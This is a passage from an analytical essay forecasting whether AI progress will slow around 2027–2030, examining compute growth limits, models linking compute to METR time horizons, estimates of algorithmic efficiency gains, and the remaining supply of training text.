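| Electricity | Perhaps around 2029 | Labs have to wait for new power plants |
| Funding | Around 2029, or sooner if revenue stalls | Growth falls towards 1.4- or 1.5-fold a year |

A substantial slowdown between 2027 and 2030 therefore seems more likely than not, even if some of these estimates are wrong. Developers can get around the limit on run length by buying more chips, for example, but they would then reach the limits on factories, power and money sooner. The most plausible way to avoid a slowdown is for AI revenue to keep multiplying for several more years, but factories and power plants would still take years to build.

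The record of such predictions is a reason to be cautious about this view. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected spending on training runs to level off, but it kept multiplying. TrendForce expected growth in cloud spending to slow to 24% in 2026, but growth exceeded 100%. The lead-time analysis predicted spending and Hyperion's progress poorly, but it allowed for a year or two of continued growth in training compute, so its main prediction can barely be tested yet. *Slowdown After 2028* can't be properly tested until the end of the decade.

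Compute growth has slowed before, however. Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown among the largest training runs around 2018, after which their compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Growth in chip sales has fallen more sharply since 2023, from about sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. Labs have probably kept training compute growing faster than that by training models for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't keep doing either for many more years.

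## How much would slower compute growth slow AI capabilities?

How much a slowdown in compute between 2027 and 2030 would hold back AI capabilities depends largely on whether algorithmic progress slows with it.

Parker Whitfill of MIT, the independent researcher Ben Snodin and METR's Joel Becker studied the effect of slower compute growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

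### From compute to time horizons

The model starts from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The product A × C is effective compute, and in this model the time horizon depends on nothing else. The researchers leave the function F open at this stage.

The second equation is an ideas production function, which the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

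dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The positive constant λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, four times as much experimental compute doubles the speed of improvement. The positive constant β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

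For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

where "growth" means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. After a change in E, algorithmic progress takes time to settle at its new rate. The researchers estimate that it gets halfway there within months, or slightly longer in a slowdown.

The first equation also implies that

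growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises if training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a lab's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the two results combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

The last step relies on history. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant as well. F must then be a power law, with the horizon proportional to (A × C)^γ. If the same power law continues to hold, a forecaster can calculate

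future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

The two historical trends can't establish on their own that compute causes the growth in horizons. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio between their growth rates, even if neither affects the other, and OpenAI's staff also grew throughout this period. The causal claim comes from the two equations.

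### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

The researchers tested part of their model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should produce a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

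The test used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

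The line flattened somewhat at the top, where extra compute raised the horizon by less than expected. This may be because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which was relatively little for the largest. The researchers therefore estimated how much compute a model with the best balance of size and data would have needed to predict text as accurately. With this adjusted figure, R-squared rose to 0.949 and the line flattened less.

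The estimate of γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. Growth in research compute has a larger total effect because it also improves the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts λ ÷ β at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With that value, a tenfold increase in research compute eventually makes the horizon about eight times as long.

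This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens time horizons fairly regularly, although it comes from only two families. But the test held algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, as the model's most pessimistic conclusion assumes. The researchers also used the model to estimate past algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to other estimates. However, the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

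### What a halving would do to a forecast

Suppose time horizons double every seven months while compute grows fivefold a year, and compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold. The ratio of the growth rates is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.57, so the doubling time lengthens to 7 ÷ 0.57, or about 12 months. Over three years, horizons become 7.6 times as long, but someone who extrapolates the old trend expects them to become 35 times as long, a forecast that is too high by a factor of about 4.6.

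This is only an illustration, because the fivefold figure is for the training compute of the largest AI models, whereas the model here uses total research compute. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as its time horizons, or closer to 3.3-fold a year.

The result also depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year regardless of compute, growth in effective compute would fall by about a quarter. If algorithmic progress instead depends on both staff and experiments, with staff getting about two-thirds of the weight, the researchers estimate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect stays large because training compute still raises the horizon directly, and because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite higher estimates for leading labs, of two-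 to threefold a year.

| What happens to algorithmic progress when compute growth falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold | New doubling time | Old trend too high after three years by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| It slows in proportion to compute | 12.3 months | 4.6 |
| It also depends on staff, who grow 1.6-fold a year | 11.2 months | 3.8 |
| It also depends on staff, who grow 3-fold a year | 10.4 months | 3.2 |
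| Efficiency keeps tripling every year | 9.4 months | 2.5 |

Even in the last row, a forecaster who ignores the slowdown makes a substantial error. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected something like the middle rows. They thought limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that developers would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

Labs could also soften a slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Tripling that share to 30% would reduce experiments by less than a quarter. With the researchers' values for γ and λ ÷ β, this would eventually make the time horizon about 1.5 times as long, equal to roughly four months of growth at the old pace. A lab can make this shift only once or twice.

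### The projections for OpenAI

The researchers applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that performance per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

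With this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon (about 167 hours of human work) at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because horizons at that success rate are shorter and more of their growth toward one month happens after compute slows. For the same reason, a forecaster can ignore the slowdown with little loss of accuracy when predicting next year's horizon, but not when predicting a distant milestone, such as when AI will handle month-long projects.

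The delays get much longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When the researchers fitted a curve that allows γ to fall as compute increases, R-squared rose to 0.972, and the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. That five-year difference depends on a few points at the top of the two model families.

These projections are already out of date. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, it would reach 40 hours around the start of 2028, not counting any delay from slower compute growth. The report that Faisal relays puts the 40-hour horizon more than a year earlier. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in mid-2027, six years before the model's date.

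This forecast was also too low, but it provides little evidence about the effect of slower compute growth, because the projected slowdown had not begun. The researchers had started from too low a growth rate.

### Is the ratio really constant?

The faster growth is a bigger problem for the claim that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had been growing at about the same rate, so research compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year to explain the faster horizon growth. OpenAI's planned tripling of compute spending in 2026 would increase its total compute only about 4.5-fold if each dollar bought 1.5 times as much, and part of that compute went to serving customers.

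Something else must have contributed. The model's measure of research compute leaves out inference compute, for instance. The model also includes new training methods such as RL only as an increase in A, which is supposed to follow from experimental compute. If these sources of growth continue, slower compute growth will matter less than the model implies. If they fade as compute growth slows, it will be hard to separate the effects of the two slowdowns.

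Two other findings give reasons to doubt a fixed power law. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, a straight line fitted the trend since 2019 slightly less well. Nguyen and Fithian's finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes also implies that a given increase in compute should lengthen the horizon more in that range than above it. The historical ratio includes the years when models crossed this range, so it may be too high for the future.

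The ratio could also rise. METR (2026) notes a good argument that an AI as generally capable as a person would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do tasks of any length. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, even if compute did not. There is little data on when this might begin, and METR points out that some forecasts are extremely sensitive to the timing.

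### What if algorithms and compute can't be separated?

The model also multiplies A by C, as most definitions of effective compute do, so an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this is wrong, citing evidence that efficiency has improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case they describe, capability depends on

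min(A, C) × C

which means that better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If C stops growing, capability eventually stops too, no matter how good the algorithms become. Slower compute growth could then do more damage than in the original model, where algorithmic progress never stops completely.

But the same paper offers another explanation for the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for other kinds. If compute became scarce, they would look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as some university researchers already do. This seems plausible, though changing direction would take time and such methods may be harder to find.

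### Putting researchers back in

The main version of the model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so it rules out self-sustaining progress driven by AI doing the research. The researchers acknowledge this and say their forecasts apply only until such progress begins. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI doing research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though METR has no decisive evidence.

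METR's later projection, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), shows how much this assumption matters. It keeps the ideas production function but uses both compute and labour as inputs. As AI takes over more research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, so a shortage of researchers limits progress less. The model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, with the rate continuing to fall slowly for decades. It also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. Despite both slowdowns, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in 2032 in the median simulation.

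The two models measure different things, so this date isn't directly comparable with the 2033 date for one-month tasks. But automating nearly all AI research is much harder than completing half of one-month software tasks, so METR's model is clearly more optimistic. Its parameters are mostly educated guesses, and METR says it probably can't test the model on earlier years, when AI automated very little research. In this model, slower compute growth seriously delays progress only if labs also run out of new methods worth spending resources on.

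### Forecasters with different trends

Suppose horizons now double every 3.6 months and compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If horizon growth slows in proportion, the doubling time becomes 6.3 months. After three years, a forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time would still be too low by a factor of about 1.5, while one that extrapolated the 3.6-month trend would be too high by a factor of about 20. That factor of 20 would fall to about 6 if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year despite the slower growth in compute.

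Forecasters may get some warning, because labs need time to turn new chips into experiments, better algorithms and finished models. If forecasters see growth in research compute slowing, they can lower the rate of progress they predict before the slowdown appears in benchmark results. But labs publish little about how they divide their compute, and chip sales and capital expenditure are only rough substitutes for that information.

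## Will algorithms keep getting more efficient?

Whether algorithmic efficiency can keep tripling each year while compute growth slows depends on where past efficiency gains came from. Researchers disagree about both the source and the size of those gains.

### How to measure efficiency

Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new training method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10.

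The usual historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. They started from a scaling law:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other values come from the fit. To allow for better algorithms, they multiplied N by e^(n × t) and D by e^(d × t), where t is the release date in years. A newer model then behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at a rate of n + d per year.

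By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

The true uncertainty is larger. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best of about 90 versions of their model, the interval for the halving time widened to 1.5–17.6 months. Their method also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false.

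### Why newer estimates disagree

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured progress with the merged scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of text prediction, and found faster progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4 times a year.

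In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead trained small models using public methods and data from different years, and found much slower progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the earlier estimates and gives a best guess for all stages of training combined.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
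| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Merged benchmarks | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Benchmark index | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 3.4 | – |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all of training | 10 | 2–50 |

(Some ranges are statistical intervals and others are the researchers' own judgement, so they are not strictly comparable.)

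Some of the disagreement is noise. For each level of capability, MIRI draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. Each line has at most eight models, and the slopes imply efficiency gains of about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be more than 200 million-fold.

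The studies also measure different things. Benchmark scores include gains from later stages of training, which measures of text prediction leave out, but they also rise when developers train models specifically for the benchmarks. Experiments on small models miss improvements that only help large ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI systems that do AI research and finds that existing estimates differ more on efficiency than on any other input.

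### Cheaper copies of old capabilities

The highest estimates describe catching up, which means using less compute to reach a capability that some model already has. Forecasts of the best available system depend instead on how quickly better algorithms improve the strongest models. This frontier rate is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have done with today's compute, and usually nobody has run that test.

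Catching up is easier because competitors know that the capability is possible and may learn how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and this kind of distillation does not make the small model stronger than the larger one.

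Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

That estimate of compute's share may be too high. They estimate that the best model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is eight times the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI could identify. A more plausible figure would reduce compute's share, though compute would probably still be the largest factor.

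Regulators could use MIRI's estimate to judge how soon smaller developers will match today's best models, but forecasters would greatly overestimate progress at the frontier if they multiplied the estimate by compute growth.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the historical trend. Extrapolating that trend gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold by 2023, though Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large.

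The researchers first removed innovations from a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for innovations the researchers had not tested, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

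They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 compute budget of about 10²² FLOP gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers.

Another change that mattered more at larger scale was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. This correction raised efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels, and everything else raised it about 2.6-fold. All the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account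 for 88% of the total.

A little algebra shows how such a gain can grow without any new ideas. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is a × C^(−p) with the old method and b × C^(−q) with the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

(a ÷ b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

This factor rises with compute, C. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that larger models alone raise the efficiency of modern Transformers, measured against LSTMs, by about 63% a year. Compute in their data grew 4.1-fold a year, so the exponent on C is about 0.35. With that exponent, measured efficiency rises about 75% a year if compute grows fivefold a year, and about 37% if it grows 2.5-fold. If compute stops growing, this part of algorithmic progress stops too.

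The same series of models shows no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who estimates the gains from compute using recent Transformers, then adds an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs, counts some of the same progress twice.

At 2017 compute budgets, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, so roughly half of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, was available without any further growth in compute. The 88% therefore does not mean that almost all progress would have stopped if compute had stopped growing. But switches like the one from LSTMs to Transformers are rare, and nobody can plan when the next one will come.

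The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also have scaled better with better tuning. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way. The study also covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain.

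### Discovery needs compute too

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because researchers need it to run experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
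| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of training compute, chip prices and how fully the chips were used. Those cost figures have wide error bars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

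The other 90% of OpenAI's spending would pay for only about nine more runs as expensive as the final ones. Labs therefore have to test most ideas on smaller models, where the results can mislead them. An idea that works only at large scale may look useless in a small test. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation on model size was wrong partly because its experiments were too small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that correcting it took two years partly because this required many expensive training runs.

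Cunningham and colleagues suggest that scarce compute might instead push researchers toward methods that use less of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, is a popular example. But Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft, which has far more compute, used it 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text written by larger models, so this efficiency depended on larger models that someone else had already trained. Mertens and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between the size of a company's models and its efficiency.

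More direct evidence is lacking. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily labs can replace experimental compute with researchers was inconclusive. They propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

A slowdown would probably leave labs with fewer new chips for experiments, but also make them try harder to economise. If the largest training runs stopped growing while total research compute still grew a little, labs could also test ideas at closer to full size. But they might use much of the resulting efficiency to make existing capabilities cheaper, which would not raise the best score.

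### Better algorithms or better data?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count all gains that training compute does not explain, including those from better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the name misleading.

Patel and Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, then trained models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

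Experiments with small models may exaggerate the value of good data, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. But data also matters in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, the average benchmark score ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on which of three datasets was used. These runs used almost 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. The difference between datasets was larger than the benefit of the new network design the paper studies.

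Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the historical gain from data was at most about threefold, and they consider even that highly uncertain. The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Patel and Han used mostly multiple-choice questions, for which carefully selected web text is good preparation.

Some data gains are hard to repeat. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only up to a point. Rewriting the text can help, since a model often cannot use a fact it has seen a hundred times in the same words but can use it after seeing it phrased in different ways. However, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeating or paraphrasing text brings diminishing returns and larger models benefit less. Their models had at most 600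 million parameters, so this too is small-scale evidence.

Developers can also pay experts to write new material, which takes little compute. Producing synthetic data takes more compute and, when the data comes from distillation, a stronger model to learn from. Data is therefore the part of algorithmic progress that depends least on compute, though it still depends on it somewhat.

### How much progress would survive a slowdown?

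Studies at a fixed, small scale give only a rough idea of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, because they leave out gains that come from training larger models. In Patel and Han's study, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates from Gundlach's group of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

Suppose that efficiency now triples each year, that 1.57-fold of this would continue regardless of compute growth, and that the rest slows in proportion to compute growth. If compute growth then falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, efficiency growth falls from 3-fold to about 2.3-fold. In the simple model where time horizons depend only on effective compute, their doubling time lengthens from seven months to about 11. After three years, extrapolating the old trend would overestimate time horizons by a factor of about 3.6, compared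 with 2.5 if efficiency kept tripling and 4.6 if its growth slowed fully in step with compute growth.

The share of algorithmic progress that would continue through a compute slowdown could be smaller than this, because finding those improvements also required experiments and the easiest improvements to data may already have been made. It could be larger if later stages of training, which these small-scale studies leave out, keep improving without much more compute. Present evidence suggests that perhaps half of algorithmic progress is independent of compute. A forecaster who expects a compute slowdown should therefore also lower the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, but not to zero.

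## Is training data running out?

Developers can improve their data without much extra compute, but they need text to start from. So far, most of it has come from what people publish online. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while compute for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

### Why larger training runs need more text

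Enlarging a model without adding text leaves part of its loss unchanged, so developers do best to increase both in proportion. For an ordinary model, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens and N = D ÷ 20 parameters, the earlier estimate of training compute, C = 6 × N × D, gives

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

A training run with 100 times the compute therefore needs ten times the text. For the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used on Grok 4, the formula gives 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters. A run 100 times larger would need about 410 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters.

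### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It started from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. It assumed that 10–40% of this text was good enough to train on, and that training on it more than once could be equivalent to having two to five times as much. The 300 trillion therefore includes repetition, and the amount of distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

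The largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The researchers combined this trend with a projection of compute and estimated an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date would come sooner if developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text than is optimal so that it is cheaper to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027.

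Disclosed dataset sizes have been consistent with the forecast of demand. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A year later, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta reported using 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. But the leading American labs rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest training runs of 2026 came to the limit.

Stronger models may also learn less from the same stock of text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how training on a text and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. A strong model may therefore learn little from the second of two pages that explain the same thing. They also found that such near-duplicates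 become unexpectedly common once a collection reaches hundreds of billions of tokens. They couldn't measure how much this harms a large model, because they trained only small ones and used exact copies as a worst case.

### Do mixture-of-experts models need more text?

Many large models are now mixtures of experts (MoE). They contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Training compute depends on the parameters each token uses, called active parameters, so developers can train a very large model with relatively little compute.

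*Slowdown After 2028* argues that these models will exhaust the supply of text sooner. The post starts from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for its largest Llama 3 model. It multiplies this by six for a model that uses one expert in 32, which gives 240 tokens per active parameter. The factor of six is based on experiments in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), which found that models using a smaller share of their experts do best with fewer active parameters and more text.

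The post's arithmetic is correct, since replacing 20 with 240 in the formula multiplies the amount of text by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. The inputs are less certain, because the experiments used at most 10²¹ FLOP and the post applies their results to runs millions of times larger. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a different formula, for a model that uses about 8% of its experts. That formula also comes from small runs, but it gives less than half as much text as the post's, partly because it assumes a less sparse model.

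| Training compute (FLOP) | Ordinary model, 20 tokens per parameter | MoE, 240 tokens per active parameter | MoE, formula by Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 141 trillion | 65 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion | 400 trillion | 181 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 1,414 trillion | 623 trillion |

If compute grows fivefold a year, an MoE model would need the full 300 trillion tokens about 18 months earlier than an ordinary model by the post's figures, and about six months earlier by the other formula. Hardware may keep the gap closer to six months. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that the sparsest models always look best if one counts only arithmetic operations, but that a less sparse design is better after accounting for memory and communication between chips.

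These figures show how much text would make the best use of a given amount of compute. An MoE model can do well with less text. Tian and colleagues trained one on the same trillion tokens as an ordinary model, and it performed about as well with less than a seventh of the compute. A shortage of text therefore doesn't remove the advantage of MoE models unless developers respond by repeating text many times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance of MoE models began to decline when they were trained on the same text four times, compared with eight for ordinary models. MoE models still performed better than ordinary ones at up to 16 repetitions but worse at 32.

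### Repeating text

Training on the same text more than once uses compute in place of new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass through the data was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

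Beyond some point, models memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything else. The researchers predicted that, with 500 million distinct tokens, a model of 164 million parameters would do best, after about five passes. Using more compute for a larger model or more passes made the result worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues are more optimistic about larger models in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). With the same amount of text, a model of 2.2 billion parameters did better after three passes than one of 700 million did after ten, for the same compute.

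Better training methods delay the damage. Kim and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large parameter values and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, this would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to perform as well. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that hiding random words during training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data, even when they already used the stronger penalty.

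Because the need for text grows with the square root of compute, a fivefold reduction in the text needed would offset about two years of compute growth at the recent rate. But the main experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock, and labs do not have unlimited compute.

### Images, video and private messages

Images and video already exist in large quantities, so using them mainly takes compute. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, which makes the web's images equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Together they are about three times the text on the indexed web before filtering. If they were all as useful as text, they would postpone the limit by less than two years, because demand for data grows so fast.

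Video is probably less useful than that for language models. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points out that predicting the next frame of a video is much harder than predicting the next token, and that current methods handle it poorly. There is some evidence that models learn more from text combined with another kind of data than from either alone, but not that video can teach most of what text does.

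Private text is also plentiful. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that all stored instant messages total 650 trillion tokens and all stored email 1,200 trillion. But privacy law restricts the use of this text, and competing companies each hold only part of it.

### Text written by models

Developers can generate more synthetic text by using more compute. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, so quantity does not limit the use of synthetic text as training data.

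Synthetic text works best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Without such checks, models trained repeatedly on model output tend to produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Even a single round of generation produces text that is less varied than human text. Kazdan and colleagues examined 44 million synthetic documents and found that documents with nearly the same meaning became unexpectedly common at about a tenth of the collection size at which this happened with human text. A developer who doubles the amount of synthetic text may therefore get much less than twice the information.

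### Paying people to write

More money and labour can produce more paid writing, but far too slowly to replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year. That is about 88 trillion tokens, less than a third of the effective stock, and the wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

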